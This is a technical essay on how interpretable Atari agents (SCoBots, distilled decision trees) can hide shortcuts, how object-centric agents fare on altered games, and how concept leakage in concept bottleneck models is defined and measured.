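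Small trees avoid the problem only if the list contains the right relations. Kohler and colleagues distilled policies for eight Atari games into trees of up to 64 nodes. Trees that tested one feature at a time never came close to their teachers' scores. When each test could also use the difference between two features, trees with 64 nodes matched or beat their teachers in six games. This may be because, by the formula above, following a single difference across the whole range of Pong to within 5 pixels would use all of the roughly 31 tests in a 64-node tree.

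Allowing every pairwise difference gives a policy many more quantities to test, and some can be hard to interpret. Seaquest, a submarine game, has 172 features, or 54 without the constant ones, which give 1,431 pairwise differences. One test in the Seaquest program printed by Kohler and colleagues subtracts a submarine's previous horizontal position from a shark's vertical position. They argue that differences remain easy to understand because they represent things like distance along one axis, but this one isn't a distance along any axis, and it is hard to say what a policy that relies on it is responding to.

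Kohler and colleagues also asked 19 machine learning practitioners to rate four kinds of Pong policy, and the practitioners rated the team's own short programs highest for explainability, interpretability and trust. The team told participants that they did not have to read the policies carefully, and did not ask them to find a shortcut. The ratings therefore measure how readable the programs looked, not what a reader could discover in them.

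### Removing a relation but keeping the positions

When Delfosse and colleagues removed the relational concepts from SCoBots, the trees did worse in six of the nine games, but the neural versions did worse only in Seaquest. The Seaquest result is puzzling because the concepts the paper lists for its guided agent in that game include no relations.

The general pattern follows from what each kind of policy can compute. Each unit in a network's first layer multiplies its inputs by learned weights and adds the results. With a weight of 1 on P, −1 on E and zero on everything else, a unit computes P − E, and later layers can use this difference as if it were one of the listed concepts. A tree that tests one variable at a time has to represent a threshold on P − E as a staircase-shaped boundary, built from many separate tests on P and E.

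Removing a relation from the list therefore does not stop a policy from using it, because the relation is a function of the values that remain. For example, two states with the same paddle heights also have the same distance between the paddles. The rule that equal concept values lead to equal actions thus does not make the policy treat any more states alike after the distance is removed.

Delfosse and colleagues overlook this when they describe how a user might correct the Pong agent. They suggest that the user could stop the agent from applying the distance function to the two paddles, and say this kind of pruning forces the agent to rely on relevant features such as the ball. That would be true only if the opponent's height were also unavailable. In their experiment, they removed the opponent from the set of objects, which does work.

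Removing only the opponent's coordinates would not be enough either, because the SCoBots functions include the midpoint between two objects. If P and E are the heights of the player's and opponent's paddles, the height of their midpoint is M = (P + E)/2. A network can then recover the opponent's height from M and P, since E = 2M − P. To exclude an object, a designer has to remove its properties and every function that takes it as an input.

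Removing only the relation could even make the shortcut harder to find. The network could still follow the opponent, and the tree distilled from it would replace one clear test on the distance between the paddles with a series of tests on their separate positions. The tree would probably score worse too, as the trees in six games did, but a reader couldn't tell from the lower score which relation is missing.

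### Kangaroo and the missing aim

Even a short tree with well-chosen concepts can mislead a reader about what the agent's behaviour achieves. In Kangaroo, the player controls a mother kangaroo who has to climb to the top floor to rescue her joey from monkeys. Punching monkeys earns more points in total than rescuing the joey, so agents tend to stay on the bottom floor and punch. SCoBots trained on the game's own reward averaged 2,777 points, close to the human reference score of 3,035, without completing the level.

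A tree for this agent might include a rule to punch whenever a monkey is close. An agent that punches monkeys on its way up to the joey could reasonably have the same rule. A tree contains conditions and actions but not the reward that shaped them, so the reader has to work out where the actions lead. This is easy in Pong, where a point takes about 60 steps, and much harder in a game where the player has to climb several floors.

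Kohler and colleagues ranked the features that mattered most in their trees. The joey was not among the top features for Kangaroo, and the divers the player is supposed to rescue were not among those for Seaquest. The researchers then watched the agents play and saw them fighting monkeys and sharks instead.

But a tree could also rescue the joey without testing its position. Delfosse and colleagues corrected their Kangaroo agent with an extra reward. They describe it as based on the distance to the joey, but the code in their appendix uses only the kangaroo's own position and movement, because the route to the joey is always the same. It rewards her for moving left on some floors, right on others, and upwards. Agents trained with this reward completed the level every time, and a tree could imitate them using only the kangaroo's coordinates and the dangers along the way.

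The agent that punches monkeys responds to them correctly and earns the points the game offers for doing so, so its behavior is not strictly a shortcut in the sense of relying on a misleading cue. However, those points do not match the story in the game's manual. Seaquest has the same mismatch, since it rewards the player for killing enemies but not for saving divers. Kohler and colleagues corrected their Seaquest program by adding one line that sends the submarine up when a diver's position meets a condition. The corrected program saved at least one diver in 98.5% of cases, up from 18.6%. They knew what to add because they had read the manual, and a list of concepts does not include that information.

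### Ms. Pac-Man without the maze

Ms. Pac-Man eats dots in a maze while four ghosts chase her. A list of objects can give her position and the ghosts' positions but leave out the walls. Two screens can then have every object in the same place while only one has a wall between Ms. Pac-Man and the nearest ghost. The concept values are equal, so the policy must act the same way in both, although she is safe in one and about to be caught in the other.

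Leaving the maze out of the list of concepts may do little harm to the score while the maze stays the same. Because the walls never move, a tree can learn thresholds on Ms. Pac-Man's coordinates that mark where turning left is useless. With enough thresholds, the tree contains a rough map of the maze, although none of its tests involves a wall. If someone changes the maze, the thresholds still match the old one, and none of the policy's concepts reflects the change, except perhaps the positions of the dots.

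Adding the walls would allow a better policy but not guarantee one. Agents that play from pixels have the whole maze in their input, yet Blüml and colleagues found that they fail too. Their PPO agent's score fell from 7,225 in the normal maze to between 326 and 357 in three other layouts. Delfosse and colleagues suggest extending the list with the results of a path-finding algorithm, which could supply concepts such as the length of the shortest route to a ghost. Similarly, Kohler and colleagues point out that a Seaquest agent cannot learn to surface in time if the list omits the oxygen level.

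### Object-centric agents on changed games

Blüml and colleagues' study of altered Atari games covered 17 games and both object-centric and pixel-based agents. The changes ranged from recolouring a character to removing enemies. The paper's text puts the number of variations at 30, but a figure caption gives 32, which matches the list in the appendix.

People recruited online also played 15 of the games. Each person practised one game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played one variation for 15. The paper gives the number of participants as 128 in one place and 134 in another, with at least eight per game. People's scores rose in 13 of the 15 games and fell in the other two.

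The measure of change subtracts the score of random play from each result:

change = [(new score − random score in the new version) − (old score − random score in the original)] ÷ |old score − random score in the original|.

An agent that beats random play by 100 points in the original and by 70 in the variation has a change of −30%.

SCoBots with decision trees had the smallest overall drop of all the agents, at 20%. They lost less than 30% in nine of the 15 games that people also played. The pixel agents did worse, but the agents may not have trained equally long. The paper states that all agents trained for 200 million frames, while its appendix gives 40 million for some of the object-centric ones, and the original SCoBots trained for only 20 million. Shorter training may have left some agents with less performance to lose.

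Colour changes had very little effect on the object-centric agents. In Boxing, turning the player's character red cut the pixel agent's score from 99 to −1, while an agent that received only a black-and-white mask of where the objects were scored 96 with either colour. This is because recolouring an object changes no concept value if colour is not on the list of concepts. The guided SCoBots of 2024 had no colour values on their lists in any of the nine games. They also took their objects from the game's memory, so a new colour could not stop the extractor from finding an object. An extractor that works from pixels might miss a boxer in an unfamiliar colour.

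Most changes to the gameplay still caused large drops in score for every type of object-centric agent. In Boxing, for example, when the researchers switched the boxers' positions, the pixel agent's score fell from 99 to 57, but the score of the agent with the mask fell from 96 to −65. The mask had removed colour as a possible cue but kept position, and the agent evidently relied on position in a way that stopped working after the switch.

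### Does a drop prove a shortcut?

An agent could do badly on a changed game because it relied on a shortcut or because it adapts poorly to anything new. Blüml and colleagues acknowledge that earlier tests, which mostly made games harder, could not separate these explanations. They therefore use simplifications, which they define as changes that do not lower human scores. They argue that if people who have just learned the game can easily handle the change, an agent that fails must have learned to choose its actions for the wrong reasons.

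This answers the objection that the new version is too difficult, at least for the 13 games in which people's scores rose. The other two, Ms. Pac-Man and Bank Heist, do not meet the paper's definition. Blüml and colleagues suggest that human scores in Ms. Pac-Man may have dropped because players were tired or habitually followed one safe route. In Bank Heist, the variation added police cars that constantly chase the player.

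It is less convincing as evidence about the cues an agent uses. People bring knowledge from outside the game, so someone who sees that the cars in Freeway have stopped crosses the road. An agent that has learned to wait for each car to pass may wait forever, even though it is attending to the right objects. The deep Q-network scored 27 in normal Freeway and 0 with the cars stopped. That result fits an agent that waits for cars to move, but it also fits one that ignores the cars and has learned when to step forward.

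Kangaroo raises a different difficulty. The simplified version removes the monkeys and their coconuts, so the way to the joey is safe. In this version, the PPO agent's score fell from 13,525 points to 0, and the best of the six pixel agents scored 81. These agents had learned to earn points from the monkeys. The drop confirms that they had not learned to rescue the joey, but it is not evidence that they misread the screen.

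A drop on a simplified game shows that the policy does not generalise as a person's would, but finding the reason takes a more specific test, such as LazyEnemy in Pong. LazyEnemy would expose a staircase as readily as a single test on the distance between the paddles, because its result depends on how the agent plays, not on how the concepts are named.

Several of the same researchers have since become more cautious. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse and colleagues warn that some modifications change a game's objective, difficulty or best strategy, which makes score comparisons ambiguous. They recommend reporting changes to appearance, game dynamics and rewards separately. Their rewritten games also allow new changes, such as moving the ladders in Kangaroo or penalising punches. Moving the ladders would test whether an agent that climbs is using them or has memorised a route.

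### Positions relative to one object

Object-centric agents seem to be fragile partly because of how they receive positions. Most use absolute coordinates, measured from a corner of the screen. In *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026) instead measured every position and velocity from a chosen reference object, usually the player's character. They trained agents on 13 Atari games and tested them, without further training, on screens with all the content shifted and on HackAtari variations. Each test was available for ten of the games.

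For the object lists, they used either a simple network that takes all the objects in a fixed order or a transformer, which can compare any object with any other. In the table, a score of 1 corresponds to human play and 0 to random play.

| Agent | Score on normal games | Loss on shifted screens | Loss on HackAtari |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple network, absolute positions | 0.62 | 44% | 62% |
| Simple network, relative positions | 0.77 | 5% | 7% |
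| Transformer, absolute positions | 0.54 | 50% | 30% |
| Transformer, relative positions | 1.10 | about 1% | 4% |
| Pixel network | 0.69 | 88% | 7% |

These results qualify the earlier finding that networks do not need relational concepts. The large losses on shifted screens suggest that the networks with absolute positions had not learned a general way to compute distances. They may have learned separate responses for different parts of the screen. That would be enough for a good score on the normal game, which is all that the SCoBots experiment on removing relations measured.

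The HackAtari losses are not comparable with the 20% for SCoBots because Derstroff and colleagues measured scores relative to the lowest possible result, not random play, and used a different set of games. Their pixel network lost only 7%, while the pixel agents in the 2025 study lost far more.

A policy that receives only relative positions must choose the same action when the whole scene shifts, because the shift leaves every relative position unchanged. However, the policy can still infer its character's position if the list includes an object that never moves, because the distance to that object gives the character's position. Derstroff and colleagues rely on such landmarks in most of their games. They also expect relative positions to help less where the fixed layout of the screen is part of the task, as it seems to be in a maze.

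Relative positions don't prevent the Pong shortcut. With the agent's paddle as the reference object, the opponent's relative height is E − P, so the quantity the shortcut uses becomes a single input. A tree distilled from such an agent could use the shortcut in one test, where a reader would have a good chance of noticing it. The difference between the ball's height and the opponent's would still require subtracting one relative position from another, which a tree of single-variable tests can only approximate with a staircase.

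The choice of reference object determines which relations a tree can express in one line, and researchers currently make that choice by hand. Derstroff and colleagues tested how much it matters in a simple game of tag, in which the agent has to catch a target among moving distractors. The agent made 22.4 catches per game with the player as the reference object, 20.7 with the target, and 0.7 with a distractor. The same network made 1.8 catches with absolute positions, so a distractor was a worse choice than having no reference object.

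## Concept leakage: how an unlisted cue travels inside a listed concept

The SCoBots took their object positions from the game's memory. But an agent that has to find its concepts in the pixels needs a detector trained on examples, and anything on the screen can influence the detector's output. With such a detector, leaving the opponent's paddle off the list no longer guarantees that the policy ignores it, because the paddle can change the value of a listed concept.

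Researchers have studied this problem mostly in image classifiers, which choose a label for a picture, such as a bird's species. The mechanism is the same in a policy, which chooses an action instead.

### A detector that is always right and still leaks

Suppose a detector takes the Pong screen as input and scores the concept "ball above paddle" between 0 and 1. The score depends mostly on whether the ball is above the paddle, but also a little on whether the opponent's paddle is in the upper half of the screen, which is an unlisted cue. The four combinations of these two conditions are equally common.

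| Ball above the agent's paddle? | Opponent in the upper half? | Score |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 0.9 |
| yes | no | 0.7 |
| no | yes | 0.3 |
| no | no | 0.1 |

With a threshold of 0.5, the detector is always right. But suppose a tree moves the agent's paddle up only if the detector's score is above 0.8. The paddle then moves up when the ball is above it and the opponent is in the upper half, but not when the ball is in the same place and the opponent is lower. Most people would take the tree's test, "ball above paddle > 0.8", to mean that the agent waits until it is confident about the ball.

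A tree with three tests can ignore the ball and follow only the opponent's paddle. It first tests whether the score is above 0.5. If the score is above 0.5, the second test is whether it is also above 0.8. Otherwise, the second test is whether it is above 0.2. The tree moves up whenever the answer to the second test is yes. All three tests are still named "ball above paddle".

A careful reader might find it odd that a tree tests a yes-or-no concept at several thresholds, because one should be enough. Extra thresholds don't prove a leak, since a policy can have good reason to act differently when its detector is unsure. If the concept is a number, such as a distance, the reader would see nothing odd. For example, a detector could add a fifth of a pixel to the distance whenever the opponent was in the upper half, and a tree that exploited this would contain an ordinary-looking test on distance.

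### How training lets the cue in

Koh and colleagues introduced three ways to train a concept bottleneck. Let x be the input, c the true concept values and y the right answer. As before, g computes the concept values and f makes the decision. L_c measures the error in the concepts and L_y the error in the answer.

- Independent training chooses g to minimise L_c(g(x), c) and, separately, f to minimise L_y(f(c), y).
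- Sequential training chooses g in the same way, but then chooses f to minimise L_y(f(g(x)), y).
- Joint training chooses g and f together to minimise λL_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y), where λ sets how much the concepts matter compared with the answer.

In independent training, f learns only from true values. A tree trained only on 0 and 1 puts its threshold halfway between them, at 0.5, so the cue in the Pong example has no effect on it. In sequential training, f learns from scores such as 0.9 and 0.7 and can learn that a threshold of 0.8 predicts the answer better. The scores contain traces of the cue that f can use, even though the detector was never rewarded for including it. Distilling a teacher into a tree on top of a learned detector is sequential training, because the tree learns from the detector's scores.

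Joint training can increase this leakage because the detector is also trained on the error in the answer. If the cue helps to predict the answer, separating 0.9 from 0.7 more clearly reduces that error. The concept error counteracts this, since 0.7 is a poor score for a true concept, but the effect is weak when λ is small.

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* describes two papers that drew attention to the problem in 2021. Margeloiu and colleagues examined which parts of a picture influenced each concept and found that even accurate detectors relied on some irrelevant parts. Mahinpei and colleagues showed that soft scores can let f use information about other concepts or about the task. Later work has defined leakage precisely, developed ways to measure it and found evidence about what makes it worse.

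In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (2025), Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues illustrate the effect of λ with a small task. The input is seven numbers, there are two yes-or-no concepts, and the answer is yes if at least one concept is true. They trained a hard bottleneck independently and two soft ones jointly, then plotted the scores each model gave the first concept.

The hard model's scores clustered near 0 and 1, apart from a group of uncertain scores near 0.5. With λ = 1, the soft model's scores also varied with the second concept and the answer. With λ = 0.01, its scores for the first concept resembled the answer more than the concept. At a threshold of 0.5, the hard model and the soft model with λ = 1 had practically the same concept accuracy, so the usual check would not have distinguished them.

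Raising λ reduced leakage in larger experiments, but never to zero, and very high values made some models fail at the task or leak more again. Parisini and colleagues identify three further causes of leakage. One is a format that can carry more information than the concept needs, such as an unbounded score for a yes-or-no concept. Another is an incomplete list of concepts. Removing some of the concepts raised leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. The third is an f that is too simple for the task, which raised leakage in 7 of 9 comparisons. Designers often choose a simple f because people can read it, but if it cannot combine the concepts as the task requires, joint training can lead the detector to combine them instead, in a form nobody can read.

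### Leakage about the task and about other concepts

The mutual information I(A;B) is the number of bits by which knowing A reduces uncertainty about B. Let C be the true value of a concept, Ĉ its computed value and Y the right answer. For a distilled policy, Y is the teacher's action. Task leakage occurs when

I(Ĉ;Y) > I(C;Y),

meaning that the computed value is more informative about the answer than the true value is. Inter-concept leakage occurs when the computed value of one concept is more informative about a second concept than its true value is:

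I(Ĉ₁;C₂) > I(C₁;C₂).

Both definitions allow for honest correlations. "Ball above paddle" ought to be informative about the right action, so only the surplus counts as leakage.

Suppose the teacher in the Pong example moves up only if the ball is above its paddle and the opponent is in the upper half. Both conditions hold a quarter of the time, so the action has 0.81 bits of uncertainty. The score removes all of it, which makes I(Ĉ;Y) 0.81 bits. The true concept determines the action when the ball is below the paddle, but when the ball is above, the teacher is equally likely to move up or not. That leaves one bit of uncertainty half of the time, or 0.5 bits on average, so I(C;Y) is 0.31 bits. The leak is the difference, 0.5 bits. Parisini and colleagues divide this by the total uncertainty, which gives a leakage score of 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 1.

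If the opponent's position were also on the list, the same detector would show inter-concept leakage. A reader of the tree would know that the policy might use the opponent's position, but could underestimate how much.

A detector can also leak without meeting the first condition. If it is bad at recognising its concept, it may lose more information about the answer than it gains from the cue. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, avoid this problem by measuring what the computed values add for someone who already knows the true ones:

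I(Y;Ĉ | C) = H(Y | C) − H(Y | Ĉ, C),

where H is the remaining uncertainty. To estimate it, they train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true and computed concepts together, then compare how much probability each gives to the right answers. They tested the method on artificial data with 30 known levels of leakage. The estimates followed the true level in nearly every setting, but they depended on the type of classifier. A few were negative, which is impossible for the quantity itself.

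### Measuring leakage in a trained model

A simpler measurement is surplus accuracy, which is the accuracy of the model that uses its own computed concepts minus the accuracy of the best available predictor trained on the true concepts. In the Pong example, no rule that uses only the true concept can match the teacher more than 75% of the time, because the teacher takes each of two actions half the time when the ball is above the paddle. The tree with the threshold of 0.8 matches the teacher every time, so its surplus is 25 percentage points.

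Parisini and colleagues' experiments with incomplete lists show how large the surplus can be. In one set of pictures of simple solids, they removed two of the six concepts. A predictor given the true values of the other four reached 65.5% accuracy, but soft models with a small λ stayed close to the near-perfect accuracy they had with the full list. A surplus is convincing evidence of leakage only if the comparison predictor is flexible enough to make full use of the true concepts. The lack of a surplus does little to rule out leakage, since a detector's mistakes can lower accuracy as much as its leaks raise it.

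Another approach is to test concepts that should be useless for the task. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) rank the concepts by how strongly their true values correlate with the answer, weakest first. They then train two linear classifiers on the weakest concept alone, one with its true values and one with its computed values, and record how much better the second one does. They repeat this with the two weakest concepts, the three weakest, and so on through the list. The leakage score is the average gap, counting negative gaps as zero, divided by the largest possible average.

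One test used photographs of celebrities, with 39 concepts such as "bald" and "big lips", and the task was to predict the person's recorded gender. An ordinary concept bottleneck had a leakage score of 0.41, and "bald" and "big lips" seemed to contribute the most. On bird pictures, the same kind of model scored only 0.10. In the celebrity test, classifiers given all 39 concepts still did better with the computed values than with the true ones, so the model must have used something in the photographs that no concept described. Because the classifiers are linear, the method can miss information that only a more complex f could extract.

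In the more drastic shuffled-concept test, the experimenter randomly gives each picture the concept labels of another and retrains the model. The labels keep their names and frequencies but no longer describe the pictures. A model that can use only the meaning of its concepts should do no better than chance.

Park (2026), in *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, applied this test to 892-concept models for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Guessing at random would be right 1% of the time.

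| Model | Form of the concepts | Accuracy after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| Hard bottleneck | yes or no | 1.0% |
| Latent-class bottleneck | yes or no, linked by a hidden variable | 1.0% |
| Stochastic bottleneck | yes or no, with correlated scores | 5.0% |
| Label-free bottleneck | continuous scores | 65.3% |

The label-free model gets its concept scores from CLIP, a network that rates how well a phrase fits a picture. The model had reached 64.8% accuracy with correctly matched concepts, and the names made no difference to its accuracy. A set of 892 scores can preserve a lot of information about a picture even if the scores are meaningless as concepts.

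Because shuffling only tests what a design can do, Park also took models trained on correct labels and replaced their computed concepts with true values. On a ten-class version of the task, replacing 50 of the 143 concepts raised the hard model's accuracy from 86.8% to 89.3% but lowered the label-free model's from 86.7% to 77.8%. Park did not test an ordinary soft bottleneck for leakage.

Parisini and colleagues used interventions to compare two soft models that both scored 100% on the concepts and on the task. When they replaced every computed concept with its true value, one model still scored 100% on the task, but the other dropped to about 33%. The second model's f had learned to use small differences between scores, which were absent from the true values.

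But a model can pass this kind of test and still leak. Correcting the score of 0.7 in the Pong example to 1 makes the tree move the paddle up, even though the detector was already right about the ball. Across all four situations, using true values lowers the tree's agreement with its teacher from 100% to 75%. Parisini and colleagues' intervention score would still be zero, because it counts only how far the tree falls below what a predictor trained on true concepts can achieve, which is also 75%. They acknowledge that poor results on interventions reliably indicate leakage but good results do not rule it out.

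These measurements work best when the cue and the listed concept often disagree, but with a successful shortcut they may rarely do so. Suppose a teacher follows only the opponent's paddle, which agrees with "ball above paddle" 98% of the time. The true concept then predicts 98% of the teacher's actions, and a detector that leaked the opponent's position perfectly would have a surplus of only 2 points. A low leakage score from normal play is therefore weak evidence that a policy has no shortcut. The same measurement would be much more informative on a version of the game where the cue and the concept disagree more often, such as LazyEnemy.

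### Should a bottleneck leak?

Almudévar and colleagues argue that ordinary concept bottlenecks do not restrict a model to information about the listed concepts. To test this, they left some features of the pictures off the list and measured how much the model's internal concept values reduce uncertainty about those features for someone who already knows the true concepts.

For pictures of coloured solids, the ordinary bottleneck removed 18% of the uncertainty about unlisted features relevant to the task, compared with 46% for a network without concepts. It also removed 21% of the uncertainty about the object's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task. So the bottleneck limited how much unlisted information got through but did not block it.

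To reduce this leakage, Almudévar and colleagues give each yes-or-no concept a fixed target, +3 for yes and −3 for no, and penalise the detector for missing it. In the Pong example, the two situations with the ball above the paddle would share a target, so the detector would be penalised for scoring them differently. The method also adds random noise to every value, which blurs small differences. At its strongest setting, it removed all measurable leakage about the solids, but accuracy on the task fell from 100% to 30%. On ordinary photographs, it barely changed the leakage. Almudévar and colleagues see the lower accuracy as evidence that the model relies less on unlisted information, not as a fault.

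*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2026, argues that a model that uses only the listed concepts will often be too inaccurate to be worth having, because real lists are nearly always incomplete. The paper calls leakage benign if the extra information covers what the list leaves out and the information about each listed concept stays separate, so that an intervention can change it without disturbing the rest. To encourage this, the paper adds a penalty for wrong answers that the model gives when all its listed concepts have their true values.

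The main example is a model that classifies 200 bird species from only 22 of the usual 112 concepts, plus 500 unnamed values that it can use freely. It reached 73.3% accuracy, while an independently trained model without the unnamed values reached 47.6%. It recognised the listed concepts almost as well as that model and responded better to interventions. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of their five largest weights for each species, about as many as two non-leaky models that differed only in their random starting points. The paper concludes that, by the usual measures, the leaky model is no less interpretable.

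This is a strong case for leakage if the aim is an accurate model that an expert can correct, but a much weaker one if the aim is to find shortcuts. The unnamed values raised accuracy by 26 points, so they must change many of the model's decisions, and they could include a shortcut. Similar top weights don't rule this out, because hundreds of small weights can together outweigh five large ones. The paper treats shortcuts as a separate problem and does not try to show that leaky models avoid them.

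The paper also argues that an incomplete list prevents even a non-leaky model from fully explaining its predictions. This confuses explaining what the policy does with explaining what the best move would have been. If a hard bottleneck has only the ball on its list, the ball's values fully explain the policy's moves, even if they cannot explain the best move. Someone looking for a shortcut in the policy needs an explanation of what the policy does.

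Benign leakage has one advantage over the ordinary kind. In the Pong example, the opponent's position appears under the name of the ball, which misleads the reader. If it were in a separate unnamed value, the reader would know that the explanation was incomplete and could remove that value to find out how much depended on it. For future work, Almudévar and colleagues similarly suggest adding a component to hold the useful information that the concepts leave out. The two sides are closer on this point than their titles suggest, although the reader wouldn't learn what the unnamed information was from either proposal.

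### What hard concepts fix and what they cost

Rounding the Pong detector's scores to yes or no hides the opponent's position from the tree. Because this detector is always right about the ball, its rounded output is identical to the true concept and can't leak any additional information.

A detector's mistakes can still leak the opponent's position. Suppose the detector is always right when the ball and the opponent suggest the same answer, but follows the opponent in one of five cases when they disagree. Since they disagree half the time, the detector is 90% accurate. Its output matches the answer suggested by the opponent's position 60% of the time, compared with 50% for the true concept. A policy with many such concepts could combine these weak signals about the opponent.

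This may help to explain an apparent contradiction. Parisini and colleagues state that hard bottlenecks cannot leak, and their scores for such models were close to zero. But Makonnen and colleagues write that Mahinpei and colleagues had found leakage with hard concepts too, although it was weaker. The hard models of Parisini and colleagues also used independent training, so f could not learn from the detector's mistakes, as it can when it is trained on the detector's own yes-or-no output.

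How the model produces its yes or no also matters. The hard model in Park's comparison draws each answer at random, using the score as the probability of yes, and averages its predictions over the possible draws. A score of 0.9 gives yes in nine draws out of ten and 0.7 in seven, so the average still depends on the score. This could tip a close decision between two actions. A single fixed threshold avoids the problem.

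The loss in accuracy depends mainly on the concept list. Almudévar and colleagues deliberately shortened the lists used for their figures in the table, and their yes-or-no model predicts the concepts one after another.

| Pictures and concepts | Source | Soft concepts | Yes-or-no concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, 112 concepts | Park | 67.5% | 67.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 143 concepts | Park | 69.6% | 68.8% |
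| CIFAR-100, 892 concepts | Park | 39.3% | 38.0% |
| Birds, 12 of 27 groups of concepts | Almudévar and colleagues | 77.6% | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10, 64 concepts | Almudévar and colleagues | 73.8% | 68.9% |
| Coloured solids, colours of floor and wall missing | Almudévar and colleagues | 100.0% | 29.7% |

With Park's long lists, hard concepts lower accuracy by about one percentage point or less. They need not lower it at all, since Park's latent-class model also uses yes-or-no concepts and reached 72.4% on the birds, more than the soft model. For the coloured solids, the concepts left on the list are poor predictors of the answer, so the soft model's perfect score must have come largely from leakage. The hard model's collapse to 29.7% makes it a poor classifier, but it is also a clear sign that the list is missing something important.

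Hard concepts also discard legitimate information. A score of 0.55 can mean that the ball is almost level with the paddle, in which case a policy might sensibly keep still, but after rounding it looks the same as a score of 0.99. A designer can restore some of this information explicitly by adding a listed concept such as "ball level with paddle". Numerical concepts such as distances can't be reduced to yes or no, so the nearest equivalent is to round them. Rounding to whole pixels would remove most of the effect of a detector that added a fifth of a pixel to a distance, but it would not stop one that added three pixels.

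A hard output also doesn't show how the detector reached it. If a detector for "ball above paddle" looked only at the opponent's paddle, someone could expose the error on LazyEnemy by comparing the detector's answers with the ball's true position while the opponent stood still.

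## Leakage tests on game agents with learned concept detectors

The interventions on classifiers replaced concept values for one picture at a time. In a game, a researcher can replace them at every step and measure the effect on the agent's score. *Concept-based Understanding of Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior*, by Grupen, Omidshafiei and colleagues, proposes concept bottleneck policies, which are agents with learned concept detectors, for games with several players. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* (Grupen, 2023) reports a leakage test on such agents in the game Clean Up.

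### Concept bottleneck policies in Clean Up

Clean Up is a social dilemma in which several agents collect apples for themselves, but apples grow only if someone cleans the river, so an agent can benefit from others' cleaning without doing any. Each agent receives its own position and orientation and a picture of the 5-by-5 block of cells around it. One network uses this input to estimate the agents' positions and orientations and the locations of the nearest pollution and the nearest apple. A second network chooses one of eight actions from these estimates alone, so the bottleneck is strict. However, the estimates are passed on as unrounded numbers, so they could leak information beyond the concepts they represent.

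Grupen trained the two networks jointly to minimise

L = L_RL + λL_C.

L_RL is the ordinary reinforcement learning loss, which pushes the agent towards actions that earn more reward. L_C adds up the errors in the concept estimates, measured against true values from the game's program. Accurate estimates earn the agent no reward, so it has no incentive to stay in places where the concepts are easy to estimate.

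With λ at 0.5 or below, the agents played as well as agents without concepts. Above 0.75 they did worse, and at 5 or more most of them stopped earning any reward because the concept errors dominated training. Good play therefore needed a fairly small λ, and small values were associated with more leakage in Parisini and colleagues' experiments with classifiers, although λ values may not be comparable across different losses.

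To learn what the agents relied on, Grupen replaced one estimate at a time with a fixed value and recorded each agent's reward, idle time and distance from the others. The rewards of agents 1 and 2 were correlated under these interventions. The two agents also stood idle more and ended up closer together, which looked like disrupted teamwork.

Grupen then modelled the effects of each intervention as a weighted sum of the effects of as few others as possible, and counted two interventions as linked if the weight between them was not zero. Agent 1's estimates of agent 2 were not linked to agent 2's estimates of agent 1. The strong link was between agent 1's estimate of the nearest pollution's position and its estimate of agent 4's orientation. Agent 4 kept running to the river to clean it, and apples appeared in the part of the patch it had just left. Agent 1 used both estimates to decide when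 to run there and eat them. Intervening on either estimate upset agent 1's timing and made it collide with agent 2.

Agent 1's behavior resembles the Pong shortcut. Its list of concepts included the nearest apple, but it also relied on another player whose movements predicted where apples would be. Grupen could find this dependence because the list also included the other agents' orientations.

An intervention shows that the policy depends on a computed value, but that value may carry information its name doesn't describe. In a cooking game for two agents, reward dropped when Grupen replaced the estimate of the teammate's orientation, but replacing any other single estimate about the teammate had no such effect. Grupen suspected that the replacement values were unfamiliar to the policy, but values typical of normal play caused the same drop. When Grupen retrained the agents without the orientation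 concept, they relied on whether the teammate was carrying soup.

Grupen concludes that the agents had come to rely on a single brittle signal. A leak could produce the same result if the orientation estimate also carried information about where the teammate was or what it was holding. Grupen's main leakage test might have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but it used the agents from Clean Up instead.

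### Replacing every estimate with the true value

To test for leakage, Grupen replaced all of the agents' concept estimates with the true values at every step, over 100 trajectories for each of five random seeds. As in the interventions on classifiers, a drop in performance would suggest that the second network had used leaked information. Average reward fell very slightly. Grupen concludes that there may be some leakage but that the estimates mostly represent the concepts they are named after.

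The change in reward combines at least two effects:

change in reward ≈ gain from correcting wrong estimates − loss of leaked information.

The gain could be substantial in Clean Up. The agents have no memory, so when agent 4 is outside agent 1's 5-by-5 picture, agent 1 can only guess agent 4's orientation from other evidence, such as the apples in view. The true values then give agent 1 information it could not have had, and the resulting gain could mask a similarly large loss of leaked information. The drop could also overstate leakage, because the second network learned from imprecise estimates and may handle exact values badly even if nothing leaked. The small drop is therefore modest evidence against heavy leakage.

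Grupen also trained agents for the cooking game in which the reward signal could not reach the concept detector. These agents earned about as much reward as the jointly trained ones, which suggests that the joint agents' success did not depend on information that the reward signal had added to the concept estimates. But the second network could still have used extra information that was in the estimates by accident, as can happen in any sequentially trained model.

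### A ball position guessed from the opponent's paddle

The test is also weak when the leaked cue and the true concept agree in the tested games. In a hypothetical case, a learned detector for Pong has to estimate the ball's height in every frame, but the ball flickers and is missing from some frames. In those frames, the detector outputs the height of the opponent's paddle instead, which in normal play is within 3 pixels of the ball's. The policy is the decision tree from the earlier Pong example, which moves the agent's paddle towards the estimated ball height unless the two are nearly level.

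Every test in this tree refers to the ball. The reported height differs from the true height by at most 3 pixels, so substituting the true height would hardly change the score, and the detector would pass the leakage test.

Suppose the opponent stops at a vertical position of 60, as in LazyEnemy, while the ball travels towards the agent. The agent's paddle starts at 100 and moves 4 pixels per frame. Larger numbers are lower on the screen.

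| Ball visible? | True height of the ball | Reported height | Agent's paddle | Tree's move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | 120 | 120 | 100 | down |
| no | 130 | 60 | 104 | up |
| yes | 140 | 140 | 100 | down |
| no | 150 | 60 | 104 | up |

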